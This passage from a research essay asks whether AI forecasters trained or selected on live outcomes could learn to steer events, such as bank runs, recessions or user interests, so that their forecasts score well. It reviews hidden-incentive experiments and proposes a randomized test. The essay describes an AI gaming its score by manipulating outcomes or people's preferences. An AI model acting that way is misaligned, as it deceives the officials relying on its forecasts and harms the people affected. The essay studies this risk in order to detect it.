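| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | No, for the same reason |
| Fitting a model to the outcomes of its published forecasts | No, but it can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast |
| Reinforcement learning on live questions | It can, depending on which answers it compares |
| Keeping the system with the best live record | Yes, if each system influences its own events |
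| Rewarding user approval | It can, if users prefer forecasts that good news follows |

A model trained on old newspapers can still learn that forecasts have influence, because the papers contain stories of bank runs and of people who talked up shares they owned.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely, is now a common way to train forecasters. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used it on a model with 14 billion parameters. For each question, the model gave a probability p that the event would happen and received a reward of −(p − y)², where y was 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that honest forecasts earn the most reward under a strictly proper score, provided that the model has no information about the outcome beyond the dated information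 it may see. But the proof concerns questions that have already been resolved, so it does not guarantee this for a forecaster whose answers affect events.

This training can still produce forecasts that look like steering. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outcome-based rewards improved accuracy scores by 5–10% in earlier work, but that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. A forecaster that steers outcomes under the quadratic rule may also forecast 0% or 100%. An auditor who found such forecasts would therefore need to check whether the model also made them about events it could not influence.

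When a model is retrained on the outcomes of its published forecasts, those forecasts may have changed the outcomes. Ordinary gradient training treats each outcome as given, so it corrects errors without rewarding the model for influencing outcomes. In Hudson's intensive-care example, extra care cuts a patient's chance of death from 90% to 20%, and the unit gives it only if the forecast is above 70%. If the forecast is below the threshold, more patients die than predicted and training raises it. If it is above, fewer die than predicted and training lowers it, so the forecast never settles. A predictor that chose the best-scoring number would announce exactly 70%. The unit would then withhold the extra care, and 90% of the patients would die.

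A model can also affect its own training data without any outside reader. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the theory to "self-evolving" language models, which influence the prompts and responses used in later training. It treats a performatively stable model as the goal, so it studies where this process settles rather than deliberate steering.

### Live questions and live records

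*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on events that have not happened yet. The model searches for evidence, gives a probability and receives its reward once the outcome is known. This training could reward steering if people who can affect an event read the forecast before the outcome is decided.

Whether it did so would depend on a detail of the method. FutureWorld uses an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In the recession example, where a forecast of p leads to a true chance of 0.2 + 0.5p, the model might answer 0% once and 40% once. The table shows the expected squared error of each answer, depending on which one the ministry publishes.

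| Published forecast | True chance of recession | Error of the 0% answer | Error of the 40% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

If the ministry publishes each answer half the time and training scores both against the same outcome, the 40% answer does better, with an average error of 0.22 against 0.30. But if the two answers go to two similar countries and training scores each against its own country's outcome, the 0% answer does better, with an error of 0.20 against 0.24. Comparing answers to the same question therefore removes most of the reward for making the world more predictable, for much the same reason that Hudson's competition between predictors does. This conclusion follows from the reward formula, and no experiment has confirmed it.

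A government that chooses between suppliers on accuracy scores alone can reward steering, even if neither supplier trained its system to steer. Suppose one system advises a hundred countries that the chance of recession is 40%, another advises a hundred similar countries that it is 0%, and both forecasts are self-fulfilling. About 40 countries in the first group will have recessions, and none in the second will. The second system will score better because its forecasts left no uncertainty about the outcome, so the government will choose it.

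Testing both systems on the same events helps, but it favours whichever one people already read. In the bank-run example, a newspaper might publish one system's forecast of 90% and secretly test a rival that says 10%. Runs would follow 90% of the time, giving the published system an expected squared error of 0.09 and its rival one of 0.73. The rival would look much less accurate, though its forecast would have been just as accurate if the newspaper had printed it instead.

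User approval is a less direct reward. Krueger and colleagues note that a system trained on human feedback could improve its ratings by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An official who rated forecasts immediately would reward whatever seemed convincing or welcome, while one who waited for the outcome might give higher ratings to forecasts that preceded good news. If officials waited, a model that advised on many banks could learn to forecast a 10% chance of a run rather than 90%, as if it received a bonus for every day without a run. This mechanism is plausible, but no experiment supports it.

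### The experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests to find out which training methods would reveal an incentive that the designer wanted to keep hidden. In one, a program repeatedly guessed two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for both. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to guess in the next round. A program that did this accepted a larger error now to make its later task easier, like the adviser whose false alarm led a ministry to fix its exchange rate.

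The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program played against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximize only its current reward, so it should have defected every time. If it mostly cooperated, it had learned to improve its future circumstances despite this objective.

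Under ordinary training, programs almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Programs often failed when populations were large and replacement was frequent. The reward for each move was the same as before, but selection favoured programs whose earlier moves had given them better conditions.

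Two further experiments helped to explain the failures. Programs again learned to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an algorithm that maximised total reward over several rounds, but not when the algorithm maximised reward over only one round. This suggests that steering can appear whenever some part of the training process optimises over a longer period than the program itself does.

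The other experiment had no selection step and used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move from past results. In 10 of 30 runs, the program learned to cooperate most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated just after an earlier cooperation, when rewards were higher, and so it credited its current move with the benefits of the previous one. It learned to cooperate only from a specially chosen starting point, and otherwise always learned to defect. A forecaster that issued calm forecasts for months could make a similar mistake. Its earlier forecasts could calm depositors and make the later ones score well, and it could then learn that calm forecasts earn good scores.

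Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a program makes its environment easier, the next program placed there gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced steering to nearly its ordinary level in both tests, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time in some small populations.

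The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service, in which a program predicted which article each user would choose. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users also became more or less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate programs, population-based training caused larger changes only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a program had to predict fairly well before it could benefit from its influence.

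Context swapping did not reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think this was because the copies of the news service diverged, so a program needed to behave differently in each. Governments that rotated advisers between countries would face the same difficulty, because a forecaster that had learned how one country's depositors reacted might be wrong about another's.

These experiments show that changing the training method can produce steering even when the measure of success stays the same. They give little indication of how likely steering is in a modern forecaster. In the prisoner's dilemma test, each program trained by ordinary methods had a single number that determined how often it cooperated, and in the news service the influence on users was part of the design. No one appears to have published a replication or a version with language models.

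*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* proposes a version of the test for language models and explains why its results could be hard to interpret. The original tests evaluate training methods, but a language model has already been trained and must somehow learn its goal. If a prompt sets the goal, the result may depend on the wording. Researchers could instead train the model further on the game, rewarding only the current round. Even then, the model might cooperate because it is imitating far-sighted people in its training text, or defect because it recognises a published test. A commenter suggested using an invented language to make imitation less likely. The proposal reports no results.

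### How good current forecasters are

Developers still train and test AI forecasters mostly on past events. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays events date by date and hides the outcomes and market prices from the model. This lets researchers compare models on identical questions, but it can't test whether forecasts influence outcomes, because the events have already happened. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of these methods, Xu et al. (2026) warn that resolved questions may appear in a model's training text, so a good score can partly reflect memory.

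Researchers usually measure forecast accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table combines results for the 2024 ForecastBench test compiled in *Foresight Arena* (2026) with results from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records.

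| Questions | AI system | AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2024 | Best language model, without the crowd's forecast | 0.136 | 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public |
| 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.161 to 0.183 | 0.084 for the site's crowd |
| 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters, on other questions |

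The rows are not comparable because some sets of questions are much harder than others. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the developers' technical report on one specialised system, describes the system's forecasts as indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and systems released in 2026 may do considerably better. Greater accuracy would make officials more likely to rely on a forecaster, which would increase its influence whether or not it had learned to steer outcomes.

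Nobody appears to have tested whether current AI forecasters account for their own influence. The closest evidence is Spiro's study of whether language models have changed human forecasts. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and tested whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards later models' forecasts. They had, but the models and the crowd had both moved towards the right answer. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the crowd moved 0.23 percentage points towards the models for every ten points between them, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

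The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also used models from 2025 to stand in for whatever Metaculus users might have consulted in early 2023. Those users were more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than an inexperienced official would to defer to a model.

Spiro also found, more importantly for governments, that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between people. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A ministry that consulted three suppliers could receive almost the same mistake three times and take the agreement as confirmation. If depositors were close to the threshold in the bank-run example, an overestimate of that size could start a run without any steering.

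### Could a predictor steer by reasoning alone?

People who doubt that ordinary training produces steering point out that a predictor needs some reason to prefer one outcome to another. Rubi and Johannes argue that reporting a true estimate is simpler than maximising a score. Both require working out the probability, but maximising the score also requires calculating which number to announce. On historical questions, this extra calculation does not improve the score under a proper scoring rule, so training does not reward it. In their example, forecasts of 80% and 30% are both self-consistent. A predictor that maximises its score would choose 80%, because that outcome is easier to predict, while one that reports its true estimates would have no preference.

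This is a good argument, but real scoring rules are not always exactly proper. AlphaBet notes that a logarithmic score is no longer proper when developers put a floor under the probabilities to avoid infinite penalties. With the 0.1% floor that Forecast-Dojo uses, a forecaster that believes an event has a 1-in-500 chance scores slightly better by announcing zero. Training on resolved questions can therefore slightly reward a forecaster for thinking about the score instead of just reporting its estimate. The effect is limited to very unlikely events, but these may include some that matter to a ministry, such as wars.

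Hudson's concern about models that behave differently after release does not depend on such flaws. As Armstrong warned, a capable model might work out from general knowledge that some forecasts are self-fulfilling. But knowing that 10% and 90% would both be accurate gives it no reason to choose one over the other. Rubi and Johannes think a predictor that considered only the current question would probably give the first self-consistent forecast it found or, if it knew of several, the one with the highest expected score.

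A predictor could also reach a self-fulfilling forecast without searching for one. If it has learned that its forecasts usually come true, it will assign a low probability to any imagined future in which its forecast fails. It may then keep revising the forecast and the imagined future until they agree. If a minister tends to do whatever the adviser predicts, each forecast also makes the minister's behaviour more regular and the next forecast more confident. The minister ends up following the adviser, but this is not steering, because nothing chooses the forecast for the outcome it would produce.

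Rubi and Johannes offer some reassurance about where this process would lead. If a forecast showed readers that their own plans would end badly, they would change those plans, and the forecast would turn out wrong. The forecasts that come true should therefore tend to be ones that seem acceptable to their readers. Rubi and Johannes recognise that panics are the important exception, because each investor who expects a falling market has good reason to sell.

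Given the simplicity argument, a system that has learned only from past events is unlikely to steer outcomes deliberately, but its influence could still be harmful. The risk of steering is greater when organisations reward or select systems based on outcomes that the systems' own forecasts have affected. Even without such feedback, a model that had learned to pursue a high score as a goal could work out that steering would raise its score, and tests on past events cannot detect whether a model has learned that goal.

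### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this on many low-stakes events that people influence. For instance, a council might publish forecasts of whether too few volunteers will turn up to neighbourhood clean-ups. Suppose the probability of a poor turnout is 0.3 without a forecast and 0.2 + 0.5p once residents have read a forecast of p. It rises with p because people dislike being one of the few who come.

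For each clean-up, researchers would toss one coin to decide whether to tell the system that residents will read its forecast, and a second to decide whether the council actually publishes it. Three kinds of forecaster would then each behave differently.

| Type of forecaster | Forecast when told nobody will read it | Forecast when told residents will read it | True chance after residents read the second forecast | Expected squared error |
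|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 30% | 30% | 35% | 0.23 |
| Seeks a self-consistent forecast | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Maximises its score | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |

The forecaster that steers has the best score, so accuracy alone would be misleading. Comparing the forecasts made under the two instructions would identify this forecaster quickly. Measuring its effect on turnout would take longer, because it would take about 300 clean-ups in each group to distinguish a 20% chance of poor turnout from a 30% chance.

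Using a coin toss to decide whether to publish a forecast would show whether residents were responding to forecasts at all. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls an outcome *forecast-invariant* if its probability does not depend on the forecast. Researchers should include some questions about such outcomes, such as whether it will rain. If a model also changed its rain forecasts when told that people would read them, it might just be more cautious in public rather than trying to steer outcomes.

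To learn the shape of the reaction function, researchers would need to publish clearly different numbers for similar events. Using several suppliers might not provide enough variety, because Spiro found that their errors matched closely. The council could instead randomly raise or lower the published numbers by a few points, if residents had agreed to take part in the trial.

The same design could compare training methods. Researchers could start with identical copies of a model, then train one on resolved questions and another by reinforcement learning on live results from separate towns. They could produce a third by repeatedly keeping the version with the best record in its own town. If only the copies that learned from live results moved towards 0%, a government could reduce steering by controlling how suppliers train and select their systems. If the copy trained on resolved questions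 also moved towards 0%, those controls would not be enough.

Training on live results would need far more clean-ups than any council holds, so most of the training would have to use simulated residents. The final test should still use real residents, because a model might recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. Even a model that passed by giving honest forecasts about volunteers might not give honest forecasts about a currency crisis, where its forecast could have a much larger effect on its score.
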